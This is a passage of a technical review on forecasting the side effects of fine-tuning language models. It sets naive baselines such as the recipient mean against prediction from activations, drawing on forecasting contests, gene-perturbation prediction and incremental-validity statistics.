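Squaring the effects and adding them up over the twelve cells shows how much each part matters. The recipient effects contribute 4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.64) = 4.56 and the pair-specific effects 0.20, for a total of 4.76. Recipients therefore account for 96% of the variance, and the specific pairing of donor and recipient for 4%. Real matrices can be less lopsided. Failure modes alone explain only 8% of the variance in the training outcomes of Chen and colleagues.

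Real matrices have gaps, because a donor's effect on itself isn't a side effect and some training runs fail. With gaps, the row and column averages no longer separate the parts cleanly, so researchers have to estimate the parts by regression. Chance differences between training runs also end up in the pair-specific part.

The split can also count differences in donor strength as pair-specific effects. In the invented matrix, humour raises sycophancy and lowers refusal more than usual, while caution does both less than usual, which looks like a larger and a smaller dose of one effect. The rises and falls cancel in the row averages, so the donor effects are zero and the difference in dose ends up among the pair-specific effects. Multiplying the recipient averages by a strength for each donor, about 1.24 for humour and 0.76 for caution, accounts for roughly three quarters of the pair-specific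 variation. Real donors also differ in strength. Hunter and colleagues found that side effects tended to be larger where training had moved its own target further, with a rank correlation of 0.45. A predictor could therefore do well on the pair-specific effects just by guessing how far training will move its own target.

Copying a similar donor's row captures the recipient effects, but also that donor's quirks. If we forecast the humour row by copying the formality row, the squared errors add up to 0.06, compared with 0.14 for the recipient mean. Forecasting formality by copying humour also gives 0.06, but the recipient mean gives 0.04. Averaging over donors smooths out their quirks, so a donor has to be quite similar for copying it to beat the recipient mean.

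### Pooled scores and within-recipient scores

Over all twelve cells of the invented matrix, the recipient mean correlates 0.96 with the measured values. Within any single recipient, its correlation is −1. The sycophancy column shows what goes wrong:

| Donor | Measured | Recipient mean without this donor |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| Brevity | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Humour | 1.1 | 0.83 |
| Caution | 0.7 | 0.97 |

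Humour raised sycophancy the most, so leaving it out gives the lowest average. In general, with n donors and a column average of c, the forecast for a cell with value x is

c − (x − c) / (n − 1)

Cells with higher values get lower forecasts. With 24 donors the forecasts would be much closer together, but the correlation would still be −1 because it doesn't depend on how spread out they are.

This is an artefact of leaving the cell out. The recipient mean contains no information about donors, so the result doesn't show that it ranks them worse than chance. In the steering study, removing each behaviour's average before scoring produced the same artefact. The correlation of the study's per-target mean fell to −1.0 "by construction", so a predictor deserves no credit for beating that number.

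Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by computing base rates only from earlier runs, so every test dataset gets the same forecast for a given failure mode. The base rate's AUROC is 0.713 when they pool all cases and exactly 0.500 within a failure mode. Despite the respectable pooled figure, the base rate can't help anyone decide which of two datasets is more likely to produce deception.

A predictor that perfectly predicted the pair-specific effects in the invented matrix, and nothing else, would correlate only 0.20 with the pooled cells but 1 within each recipient. If a paper reported only the pooled correlation, this predictor would look nearly useless compared with the recipient mean, even though it is the only one of the two that helps someone choose the donor that raises sycophancy least.

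Across rows, the recipient mean has the advantage instead. It puts the three recipients in the right order for every donor, while the pair-specific predictor's rank correlation averages zero over the four rows. The recipient mean is therefore more useful for deciding what to audit after training.

In a matrix with large recipient effects, a pooled score mostly measures how well a predictor tells recipients apart, while a within-recipient score measures only how well it tells donors apart. Published correlations differ in which of these abilities they measure. Hunter and colleagues pool the cells of every trait and all three models. The steering study computes one correlation per donor and averages them, then does the same per recipient. Chen and colleagues report pooled scores as well as scores within failure modes and within datasets.

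### Cold start

A cold start is a forecast for a donor or recipient whose side effects nobody has measured. The steering study simulates this by hiding all the results for one donor or one recipient. A model that nobody has fine-tuned presents a similar problem. The test cases of Chen and colleagues combine an unseen dataset with an unseen, stronger model, but the failure modes are familiar, so the recipient mean is still available.

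The table shows which baselines a forecaster could use when one thing is new and the rest is familiar. "Borrowed" means the forecast has to assume the model resembles others. "Re-test" means asking already fine-tuned models new questions.

| Baseline | Measurements needed | New donor | New recipient | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text similarity | None, only descriptions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
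| Overall mean or base rate | Any earlier side effects | Yes | Yes | Borrowed |
| Neutral-data shift | The recipient before and after neutral training | Yes | After a re-test | After neutral training |
| Recipient mean | The recipient's change under other donors | Yes | After re-tests | Borrowed |
| Nearest measured donor | All side effects of a similar donor | Yes | After a re-test | Borrowed |
| Copying from other models | The same donor and recipient in other models | No | After re-tests | Yes |

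A new recipient is usually a smaller obstacle than the table suggests. Developers who have kept their fine-tuned models can add a column to the matrix without more training, by writing questions for the new trait and grading the models' answers. Without those models, a forecaster could copy the column of a similar recipient, as the steering study does, using probes to judge similarity. Filling in a new donor's row requires a training run, which forecasting is usually meant to avoid.

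When nobody has measured side effects on any model, only the no-change and text-similarity baselines are available. The steering study treats the per-target mean as a reference rather than a competitor because its own method does not need the matrix of measured side effects and so can still be used in this situation. Whether that is enough to rule out the per-target mean as a competitor is disputed, but a developer who fine-tunes the same model every few weeks will soon have most of the measurements it requires.

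### Why some traits move more easily than others

Recipients differ partly because the scale has limits. If a model already refuses every harmful request, training can only lower its refusal rate or leave it unchanged. The room left before the end of the scale is called headroom. A trait with little headroom is subject to a ceiling effect at the top of the scale or a floor effect at the bottom. Hunter and colleagues treat a trait as being at the floor or ceiling when more than half of its grades before training are at most 5 or at least 95 out of 100. When they try to predict A→B from the reverse effect, they drop cases in which A is such a trait and hardly moved, because A may have lacked the headroom to move.

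Researchers can adjust for headroom, but each adjustment creates its own differences between recipients. The stretching that Hunter and colleagues apply replaces a grade s with

log[(s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)]

On this scale, a rise from 50 to 60 counts as 0.40 and a rise from 89 to 99 as 2.14, more than five times as much. Dividing by the trait's spread then gives the same shift more weight for traits whose grades vary little. Domingues and colleagues divide by the largest possible rise, even when the behaviour becomes less common. A behaviour that goes from 70% to 100% gets +1, while one that goes from 70% to zero gets −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so a few large falls could dominate a recipient's average. Which traits count as easy to change depends partly on these choices.

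Knowing the headroom doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. Adding each behaviour's headroom to the steering study's ranking of signed effects did not improve the ranking overall and made it significantly worse in three of six tests. Chen and colleagues found that failure modes with higher starting rates were more likely to appear after training, but within a single failure mode, the cases in which it appeared tended to have slightly lower starting rates.

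A ceiling can't explain that second pattern, because the starting rates were around 3%. Chen and colleagues attribute most of it to subtraction, since the outcome is the final rate minus the starting rate, and a higher starting rate leaves a smaller rise. Chance would have a similar effect, because a model that happened to do badly on the test before training will probably do a little better the next time, whatever the training was.

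Traits may also move because fine-tuning undoes earlier training. Developers turn a base model, which has only been through pre-training, into an assistant by training it further, and later training on almost anything might partly undo that change. The traits that the developers changed most would then move back most easily. Hunter and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3.5-9B, and it remained after they allowed for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. If this pattern is common, another baseline would be to measure the recipient in both the base model and the assistant, and predict that it moves towards its level in the base model. This needs no fine-tuning runs, and it would work even when the donor and the recipient are both new. But it requires access to the base model, and it can't explain why traits also drift when people fine-tune a base model directly.

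A recipient's traits can also depend on which model wrote its training data. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers that three other models wrote without being asked to show any particular trait. Llama's traits shifted towards the writer's, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini. For Nemotron-120B, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance. In their main study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the example answers for every donor. The recipient mean may therefore partly reflect imitation of Claude, in which case it would change if another model wrote the data.

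A shared movement of this sort should also be visible in the activations, and there is some evidence that it is. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 24 different traits and recorded how the average activation moved on neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of movements had a positive cosine, and a component common to all of them made up about half the length of each. Write the movement for donor A as c + q_A, where c is the common part. Its reading along the direction of recipient B is then

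v_B · (c + q_A) = v_B · c + v_B · q_A

The first term is the same for every donor, so it works like a recipient mean. A forecast from activations can therefore rank recipients well just by capturing c.

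## What forecasting contests show about naive methods

Forecasters of sales, exchange rates and political events have compared their methods with naive ones for decades, and biologists are now arguing about the same comparison. Naive methods have done well in all these fields, but more complex methods have sometimes clearly beaten them when forecasters had a lot of related data.

### Measuring skill

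An error means little by itself, because some things are easier to forecast than others. Being off by 2% would be excellent for next year's share prices and poor for next year's population. Forecasters therefore compare a method's error with that of a naive method on the same cases:

skill score = 1 − (forecast's error / baseline's error)

Held-out R² is a skill score that uses squared errors and the overall average as its baseline. Other skill scores are also 0 for a forecast that only matches the chosen baseline.

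A forecast can look good against one baseline and bad against another. In the previous section's invented matrix, the squared errors add up to 4.76 for the overall mean and 0.356 for the recipient mean. A new forecast with total squared errors of 0.48 would have an R² of 0.90, which uses the overall mean as its baseline, but a skill score of −0.35 against the recipient mean.

For time series, Hyndman and Koehler proposed a related measure in *Another Look at Measures of Forecast Accuracy* (2006), the mean absolute scaled error:

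MASE = average size of the forecast's errors / average size of past changes from one period to the next

The denominator is the average error a forecaster would have made in the past by always repeating the latest value. Say a shop sold 100, 104, 102 and 105 units in four months. The changes were 4, 2 and 3, so the denominator is their average, 3. A model then forecasts 107 and 108 for the next two months, and the shop sells 108 and 106. The model's errors are 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so its MASE is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

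Repeating the last value, 105, would have given errors of 3 and 1, so the model's skill score is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25. The two measures differ because sales stayed closer to the last value than expected from past changes. A MASE below 1 therefore doesn't prove that a method beat the naive one on the test period. MASE is useful because it can be averaged over series of very different sizes, including those with many zeros, for which percentage errors don't work.

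### The Makridakis competitions

The best-known comparisons are the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. Entrants submit forecasts without seeing the outcomes, and the organisers score them alongside simple benchmarks. The table shows how entrants in each of the last three competitions did against a demanding benchmark.

| Contest | Task | Entries | Benchmark | Entries that beat it | Winner's reduction in error |
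|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 (2018) | 100,000 series, many from business and economics | 49 | Average of three simple smoothing methods | 35% | About 9% |
| M5 (2020) | Walmart's daily sales, 28 days ahead | 5,507 | Exponential smoothing | 7.5% | 22% |
| M6 (2022–23) | Relative returns of 100 assets | 163 | Equal probabilities | 23% | About 2% |

*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 forecasting methods, including the organisers' own benchmarks. The most naive benchmarks repeated the last value, with or without a seasonal adjustment. One that was harder to beat averaged three exponential smoothing methods, which give recent values more weight. According to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020), all six entries that used only machine learning did worse than this average, and only one beat the seasonally adjusted last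 value. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, so machine learning did succeed in M4 as an addition to a simple method.

Machine learning won outright in M5. *M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) describes a task with 42,840 series of Walmart sales, from single products in single stores up to the overall total. About 48% of teams beat a rule that tomorrow's sales would equal today's, and 36% beat a rule that repeated the sales of the same weekday. Very few beat exponential smoothing, but nearly all the leading entries used machine learning, mostly a method that builds many small decision trees. These models could learn from thousands of related products and use prices and holidays. M4 offered no such information, and most of its series had little to do with one another, which probably explains much of the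 difference between the two contests' results. Since the winner was the best of 5,507 entries, some of its 22% margin may also be luck.

Teams in M6 estimated the probability that each of 100 assets would rank in the top fifth of the group by return over the next four weeks, in the second fifth, and so on. The benchmark gave every fifth a 20% chance. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) reports that teams found it very difficult to outperform the market consistently. It also reports only a limited connection between teams' forecasts and their investments, so a good forecasting score didn't guarantee good investment decisions.

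### Exchange rates and political experts

*Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983), a famous economics study, tested the leading exchange-rate models on the dollar's rates against the pound, the mark and the yen, up to a year ahead. None of them reliably beat a random walk, which forecasts that the rate will stay where it is. This was true even though Meese and Rogoff gave the models the later values of interest rates, money supplies and other inputs, which a real forecaster would not have had.

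Mark (1995), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, challenged this result by finding that economic models could beat the random walk over three to four years, but later work with more data and stricter tests found much weaker evidence. Rossi's survey *Exchange Rate Predictability* (2013) concludes that success depends on the predictor, the period and the horizon. Engel and West (2005) showed that if exchange rates depend mainly on expectations about the distant future, the standard theories themselves imply something close to a random walk. A theory could then correctly explain exchange rates and still lose to the naive forecast, but being correct wouldn't make it any more useful to someone who needs a forecast.

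Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) tested political experts against naive baselines, as Meese and Rogoff had tested economic models. Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts, who gave probabilities that, for example, a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same. The baselines were past base rates and simple rules that extended recent trends. The experts did no better than the simple extrapolations, but formal statistical models did better than both. It was therefore possible to beat the naive rules, but the experts' knowledge of each case wasn't enough to do it.

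### Predicting the effects of altering a gene

Biology has a much closer parallel to fine-tuning. Disabling one gene in a cell changes the activity of others, and biologists want to predict these changes for genes that nobody has disabled yet. In a typical experiment, they use CRISPR tools to turn a gene down, off or up in a batch of cells, then count the RNA that every gene produces. Averaging over cells gives a table with a row for each altered gene and a column for each measured gene. This is the same layout as a spillover matrix, with the altered gene as the donor and the measured gene as the recipient. For every new alteration, the biologists' mean baseline predicts the average profile over the alterations in the training data, so it is equivalent to the recipient mean.

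Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, which had learned from large collections of cells before anyone adapted them to this task. In the first test, the researchers used data on 100 genes activated singly and 124 pairs activated together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The additive baseline just summed the effects of the two genes:

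prediction for A and B together = A alone + B alone − unaltered cells

All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum. The sum can't predict interactions, where a pair's combined effect differs from its members' separate effects added together. So the researchers also checked whether the models could find interactions, and none did better than a baseline that predicted no change.

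The second test used single genes absent from the training data. None of the models that could attempt this consistently beat the mean or a simple linear model. In the pair test, three foundation models' predictions for most genes hardly varied with the alteration, so these models behaved rather like a mean baseline. The linear model did consistently win when it was given information about each alteration's effects in a different cell line. Data from other interventions helped more than pre-training on large numbers of cells.

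Earlier papers had reported success partly because they used easier baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced one of the seven models and compared it with a no-change forecast, a method based on gene networks and an older deep-learning model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues point out that the older model was never designed for unseen genes. They also suspect that the linear model in another paper's comparison predicted no change for any unseen gene.

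Predicting no change is a weak baseline when most alterations share part of their effect. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) found such a shared effect in ten datasets. In one cell line, 46% of altered cells were in the phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of unaltered cells, probably because many alterations destabilise the chromosomes and the cells then stop dividing. A model that predicts this halt for every gene will match the measured changes fairly well without using any information about the gene. Across the datasets, the size of the shared effect correlated 0.95 with the score of GEARS and 0.91 with that of scGPT, one of the foundation models.

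Viñas Torné and colleagues then measured each change from the average altered cell instead of from unaltered cells. This removes most of the common shift, and every method's correlation for unseen genes fell to a low level. scGPT did slightly better than the others, and it could partly predict which alterations would destabilise chromosomes (AUROC 0.73). scGPT had learned something about individual genes, but much less than the original scores suggested.

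### Are the metrics to blame?

Several replies argue that the usual scores flatter the mean. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, give two reasons. One is the common shift. The other is that most genes barely respond to a given alteration, so an error averaged over thousands of genes says little about the few that do respond. Mejia and colleagues propose a score that gives more weight to the genes that set an alteration apart:

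R²(weighted) = 1 − Σ w(Δ − Δ̂)² / Σ w(Δ − Δ̄)²

Here Δ is a gene's measured difference from the average altered cell, Δ̂ is the predicted difference, Δ̄ is the weighted average of Δ over genes, and w is the gene's weight. Forecasting the mean makes Δ̂ zero for every gene, which gives a score of zero or less, so the formula is almost a skill score with the mean as its baseline. Mejia and colleagues reject the old metrics, and their replacement makes it harder to get credit for matching the mean.

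The weights come from the measured response, so wrongly predicting that an unresponsive gene will change does little harm to a model's score. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, list a more extreme version of this drawback for scores that use only the most responsive genes, since those genes include no negative examples.

*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* tests 13 metrics on 14 datasets to see whether each can separate a very good forecast from an uninformative one. Mean squared error often fails this test. On the metrics that pass, deep-learning models beat the mean, the no-change forecast and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive baseline too. This is evidence in the models' favour, because choosing metrics this way pushes uninformative forecasts towards the bottom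 of the scale but doesn't guarantee that deep-learning models will score above them.

A weak signal in the data can also hide a model's advantage. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on 25 datasets. For unseen genes, the correlation between predicted and actual whole profiles exceeded 0.95 on most datasets. It was highest for the weakest alterations, because a cell that has barely changed is easy to predict. Results were better for stronger alterations when the predicted changes were scored instead. PerturbNet was clearly best at identifying which genes respond, with an average overlap of 0.56, although it didn't lead on every measure.

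*Where Simple Baselines Fail* tries to separate the easy cases from the hard ones. Simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of its test cases but did badly on about 30%. On those hard cases, deep-learning models were better at predicting which genes respond and in which direction, but not at predicting the size of the response. This result needs some caution, because selecting cases where a baseline did badly favours any model that makes different mistakes. Still, it shows how an average over all cases could hide a model that is useful on the hard ones.

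Later models do beat the mean, but that may no longer be the hardest comparison. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, tested the prediction component of STATE, a recent model, with three different foundation models supplying its inputs. They also gave the same inputs to ridge regression, a simple linear method. These are the average correlations between predicted and measured changes over four cell lines, for the best of the three combinations:

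| Predictor | All unseen genes | Genes with responses unlike any in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training mean | 0.257 | 0.073 |
| STATE's prediction component | 0.438 | 0.140 |
| Ridge regression on the same inputs | 0.398 | 0.159 |

STATE's component does much better than the mean but only slightly better than ridge regression, and it does worse than ridge regression on unfamiliar responses. With the other two foundation models, ridge regression did better both overall and on unfamiliar responses. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* found that deep learning had an advantage on unusual responses, but Zhang and colleagues found no such advantage. Both findings may be right, because Zhang and colleagues tested different models and their linear baseline used learned inputs. Those inputs could contain useful information that a simple model can extract.

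*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) takes a clear win over the mean as proof that a model has captured information specific to each alteration. That is reasonable, but the information might be crude. If alterations differ mostly in strength, a model could beat the mean by scaling the common shift up or down for each one, as can happen with spillovers.

How well the mean performs also depends on which data researchers select. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen predicted whether a gene responds, or in which direction, by taking a majority vote over other alterations. This was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data. Researchers could therefore make the same model look good or bad by changing which cases they include. The review *Representation learning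 of single-cell RNA-seq data* reasonably concludes that "the jury is still out" and that the choice of metric should depend on the intended use.

### A contest for virtual cells

In 2025, more than 300 teams made final submissions to the Virtual Cell Challenge, a public contest to predict the effects of turning down genes in human stem cells. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models were not yet consistently beating naive baselines across all the metrics. Almost all of them did worse than the baseline on absolute error. The rules didn't penalise this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two metrics. One of those rewarded predictions in which the effects of turning down different genes could be told apart, and teams found that they could raise their scores on it by exaggerating the predicted changes.

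The winning team found that deep learning alone didn't consistently beat statistical baselines on two of the three metrics, so it gave its model the baseline information as inputs, including how often each gene had responded in the training data. As in M4, the best entry combined a complex method with a simple one. A plain regression model finished 15th, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025).

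The organisers made the task harder and the scoring broader for 2026. Teams had to predict responses in cell lines for which they had data only from unaltered cells, and six metrics determined the ranking (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). They could use any other data, including their own. The winner, the sequencing company Illumina (2026), credits a very large atlas of cells that it had built. The headline of DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) attributes the top seven teams' success to real experiments.

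### From contests to side effects

The time-series contests are only a loose guide to fine-tuning. Repeating the last value works because sales and exchange rates tend to stay near where they were, but the cells of a spillover matrix have no order in time. Financial prices are also especially hard to forecast because traders act on predictable changes and so remove them. Nothing comparable makes side effects unpredictable, so the tiny gains in M6 are a poor reason to be pessimistic about predicting them from activations.

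The gene experiments resemble fine-tuning much more closely. In both, researchers intervene, measure the change from an untouched control, and find that very different interventions share some effects. Compliance rises after training for either cooperation or spitefulness, much as different gene interventions can halt cell division. In both fields, comparing a predictor with a no-change forecast won't show whether the predictor captures anything beyond these shared effects.

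Hunter and colleagues had much less data, however. They trained each model once for each of 24 traits, while the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge covered 300 altered genes with about 1,000 cells each. An average over 22 training runs is a noisier baseline than one over hundreds of genes, which makes it easier to beat. But so few runs also leave little data for fitting a complex predictor, and a 9% gain like that of M4's winner would be hard to distinguish from luck.

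With single training runs, researchers also can't tell how accurate any predictor could be. Mejia and colleagues estimate this limit by using half of the cells with a given alteration to predict the other half. Splitting the test prompts for a fine-tuned model wouldn't be equivalent, because both halves would reflect the same random variation from one training run. Researchers would have to train at least some donors twice, with different random seeds. If the pair-specific effects in the two runs barely agreed, no predictor could improve much on the averages, however well it captured the model's internals.

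Biologists have used the cell line K562 for decades, but developers replace language models within months, and Domingues and colleagues found large differences between models trained on the same data. A recipient mean from last year's model may therefore also be a poor baseline for this year's. The success of measurements from another cell line suggests that copying results from other language models given the same training could be a harder baseline to beat.

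Contest entrants also commit to a forecast before they see the outcomes. This stops them from choosing a method's settings to fit the results, which is a weakness of some forecasts from activations. Organisers of side-effect studies could arrange the same thing by fine-tuning a set of models, publishing the training data and withholding the test results until every forecast is in.

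## Testing whether a predictor adds to a baseline

A contest shows which of two forecasts is more accurate, but the less accurate one can still be useful if the two combined are more accurate than the better one alone. The winners of M4 and the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge both combined complex methods with simple ones. Psychologists call this improvement incremental validity, where validity means how well a test predicts an outcome, usually expressed as a correlation.

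Hunsley and Meyer, in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, credit the idea to Lee Sechrest, who argued in 1963 that predicting better than chance wasn't enough to justify using a psychological test. The test also had to improve on easily available information, such as a brief case history, basic biographical facts and a short interview, and ideally on simpler and cheaper tests. Ten years later, Jerry Wiggins compared personality tests for job applicants with base rates, such as how often new employees succeed in general. Testing whether activations improve on the recipient mean is much the same.

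Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, give the classic example. They summarised 85 years of research on hiring, in which tests of general mental ability correlated 0.51 with later job performance. Adding a test of conscientiousness to the ability test raised the correlation to 0.60, while adding a biographical questionnaire raised it only to 0.52, even though the questionnaire was the slightly better predictor on its own (0.35 against 0.31). Questionnaire scores correlated 0.50 with ability, so they mostly repeated information from the ability test, whereas conscientiousness was unrelated to ability.

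These gains depended on the figure for ability tests, which was probably too high. People who have been hired vary less than applicants do, which lowers the correlations found among them. Earlier researchers had corrected for this, but Sackett, Zhang and colleagues showed that those researchers had used corrections suited to studies of applicants on studies of existing employees, most of which needed little correction. With the revised figure of 0.31 and the other two numbers unchanged, biographical questionnaires would add 0.07 instead of 0.01. An error in the baseline's score therefore affects the estimated gain from every predictor compared with it.

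The recipient mean has a similar weakness, because its correlation with spillover depends on how much the chosen recipients differ in how easily they change. In a study of traits that all shift by about the same amount, the baseline would look poor, and almost any other predictor would seem to add a lot to it.

### Measuring the gain

Suppose the recipient mean (the baseline, b) correlates 0.58 with measured spillover (y), as it did in Hunter and colleagues' data. Suppose also that a predictor based on the geometry of trait directions (g) correlates 0.35 with spillover and 0.40 with the recipient mean. These last two figures are invented. The baseline alone explains 0.58² = 0.336 of the variance in spillover.

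To find what geometry adds, first remove from it whatever the baseline can predict, then correlate the remainder with spillover. This is the semi-partial correlation:

semi-partial = (r_yg − r_yb r_bg) / √(1 − r_bg²)

= (0.35 − 0.58 × 0.40) / √(1 − 0.40²) = 0.129

Its square, 0.017, is the gain in R², which rises from 0.336 to 0.353. The partial correlation removes the baseline's contribution from spillover as well:

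partial = (r_yg − r_yb r_bg) / √[(1 − r_yb²)(1 − r_bg²)] = 0.118 / 0.747 = 0.16

The squared partial correlation is 0.025, so geometry explains 2.5% of the variance that the baseline left unexplained. On its own, geometry explains 12% of the total variance, but 86% of that overlaps with the baseline. This test is strict on geometry because it credits all of the overlap to the baseline. Other methods, such as dominance analysis, divide the credit differently. Hunsley and Meyer suggest that a semi-partial correlation of 0.15 to 0.20 is a reasonable contribution from the third predictor in a regression. Geometry is only the second predictor here, and its semi-partial correlation of about 0.13 is below that range.

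The result depends heavily on how much the two predictors overlap. With the correlations of 0.58 and 0.35 unchanged:

| Correlation between baseline and geometry | Gain in R² | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.123 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.057 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.017 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.036 | −0.23 |

The gain is zero when the overlap is 0.35/0.58, or about 0.60, because geometry then correlates with spillover exactly as much as we would expect from its resemblance to the baseline. With more overlap the gain returns, but geometry gets a negative weight in the regression. That could improve a forecast, but it would be poor evidence for the theory that closely aligned traits rise together.

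A new predictor that is stronger than the baseline must add something to it. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) examines how easily researchers can steer a model with individual features from a sparse autoencoder. The crowding of other features around a feature's direction had a correlation of −0.435 with the outcome. A behavioural test that needs only one run, at the lowest steering strength, had a correlation of −0.339. The paper concludes that geometry contains information beyond the behavioural test. This follows from the two correlations, because two predictors together can't explain less than the better one does alone, so adding geometry has to raise R² from 0.115 to at least 0.189. Geometry that is weaker than its baseline, as in the invented case, might add nothing.

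Partial correlations can also help rule out an alternative explanation. Hunter and colleagues used one to check whether Qwen3.5-9B's drift towards its base model was more than a general drift towards the middle of the scale. Across 24 traits, the average drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the two models, which fell to 0.72 after controlling for each trait's starting level.

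### When the baseline is noisy

All of this assumes that the baseline measures what it is supposed to measure. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows what can happen when it doesn't, using simulated data for 120 summer days. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths correlate at 0.49 because both rise in hot weather. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the correlation (−0.02), but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure of temperature, leaves a partial correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, controlling for the ratings left a false but statistically significant association 92% of the time.

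The same thing can happen with spillover. Suppose each recipient has a true sensitivity, meaning how much it would change on average over all possible donors. Sensitivity has a correlation of 0.7 with spillover and 0.6 with geometry, and geometry has no other connection to spillover. Geometry and spillover then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and their partial correlation with true sensitivity held constant is zero.

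Researchers can't observe true sensitivity, though, and have to use the recipient mean. Let its reliability, the share of its variance that reflects true sensitivity, be 0.7. Noise of this kind multiplies each of its correlations by √0.7, so the recipient mean correlates 0.586 with spillover and 0.502 with geometry. The partial correlation is now

(0.42 − 0.586 × 0.502) / √[(1 − 0.586²)(1 − 0.502²)] = 0.18

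This is slightly more than the 0.16 in the first example, even though geometry contains no information about particular pairs of traits.

More data of the same quality makes the problem worse. A larger sample makes the false correlation easier to detect without removing it, so the rate of false positives rises. Westfall and Yarkoni found that this rate is usually highest when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7.

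Hunsley and Meyer distinguish between improving forecasts and showing that a predictor contains unique information. In the example, adding geometry improves the forecast, raising R² from 0.343 to 0.364, because it provides a second noisy measure of sensitivity. That gain doesn't show that geometry contains anything unique. The behavioural test in *Look Before You Steer* needed only one steered run per feature, so geometry may have added to it partly by being a less noisy measure of the same thing.

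How noisy is a recipient mean likely to be? The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k measurements, when each has reliability ρ and their errors are independent:

reliability = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Since true sensitivity correlates 0.7 with a single cell, ρ is 0.49. Averaging over two donors gives a reliability of 0.66, three gives 0.74, and 22 gives 0.95. With 22 donors, the false partial correlation would fall from 0.18 to about 0.03. The problem is therefore serious when the baseline uses only a few training runs, but fairly mild when it uses two dozen. Adding donors won't fix it if the baseline comes from a different model, because the two models may have different sensitivities.

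Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities. For a baseline with reliability α, the corrected partial correlation is

(r_yg − r_yb r_bg / α) / √[(1 − r_yb² / α)(1 − r_bg² / α)]

In the first example, where the uncorrected figure was 0.16, this gives:

| Assumed reliability of the recipient mean | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.16 |
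| 0.9 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | −0.06 |

The apparent contribution of geometry would disappear if the average over donors had a reliability of about 0.66. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an average over 22 donors that correlates 0.58 with spillover has a reliability of about 0.93, so most of the contribution would remain.

When researchers have several measures of the same quantity, they can instead fit a latent-variable model, which estimates the reliability of the measures and the relationships between variables together. Two recipient means from separate halves of the donors could serve as these measures. Fitting such a model takes a lot of data. In a simulation where the two predictors overlapped heavily, Westfall and Yarkoni needed about 200 observations to reliably detect a true partial correlation of 0.2 when the control variable was measured without error, 400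 when its reliability was 0.8, and 2,300 when it was 0.4. With a few dozen traits, a latent-variable model would rarely give a clear answer.

A simpler remedy is to subtract each column's average from the measured spillovers and do the same to the geometry forecasts. A recipient's true sensitivity is the same in every cell of its column, so this removes sensitivity entirely, even if it was measured badly. If the remainders still correlate, geometry can help predict which donors affect a given recipient more. The correlation may only reflect which donors have strong effects in general, so it makes sense to repeat the test after subtracting the row averages too.

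Shared errors can also favour the recipient mean. Researchers normally calculate every cell in a column by subtracting the same "before" score. If that score is too low, every spillover in the column is too high, and so is the recipient mean. Part of the mean's apparent accuracy then comes from predicting a measurement error. Hunsley and Meyer warn that errors shared by a predictor and an outcome can't be detected from reliability figures. Researchers can avoid the problem here by measuring each recipient twice before training, using one score for the cells that make up the baseline and the other for the cells to be forecast.

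Predictors based on activations can benefit from shared errors too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, the probes were trained on grades from the same judge that scored the side effects. If that judge tends to grade long answers as thorough when they aren't, the probes will learn the same error and score better because of it. Grading the outcomes with a different judge would show how much this raises their scores.

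### Why the number of cells is misleading

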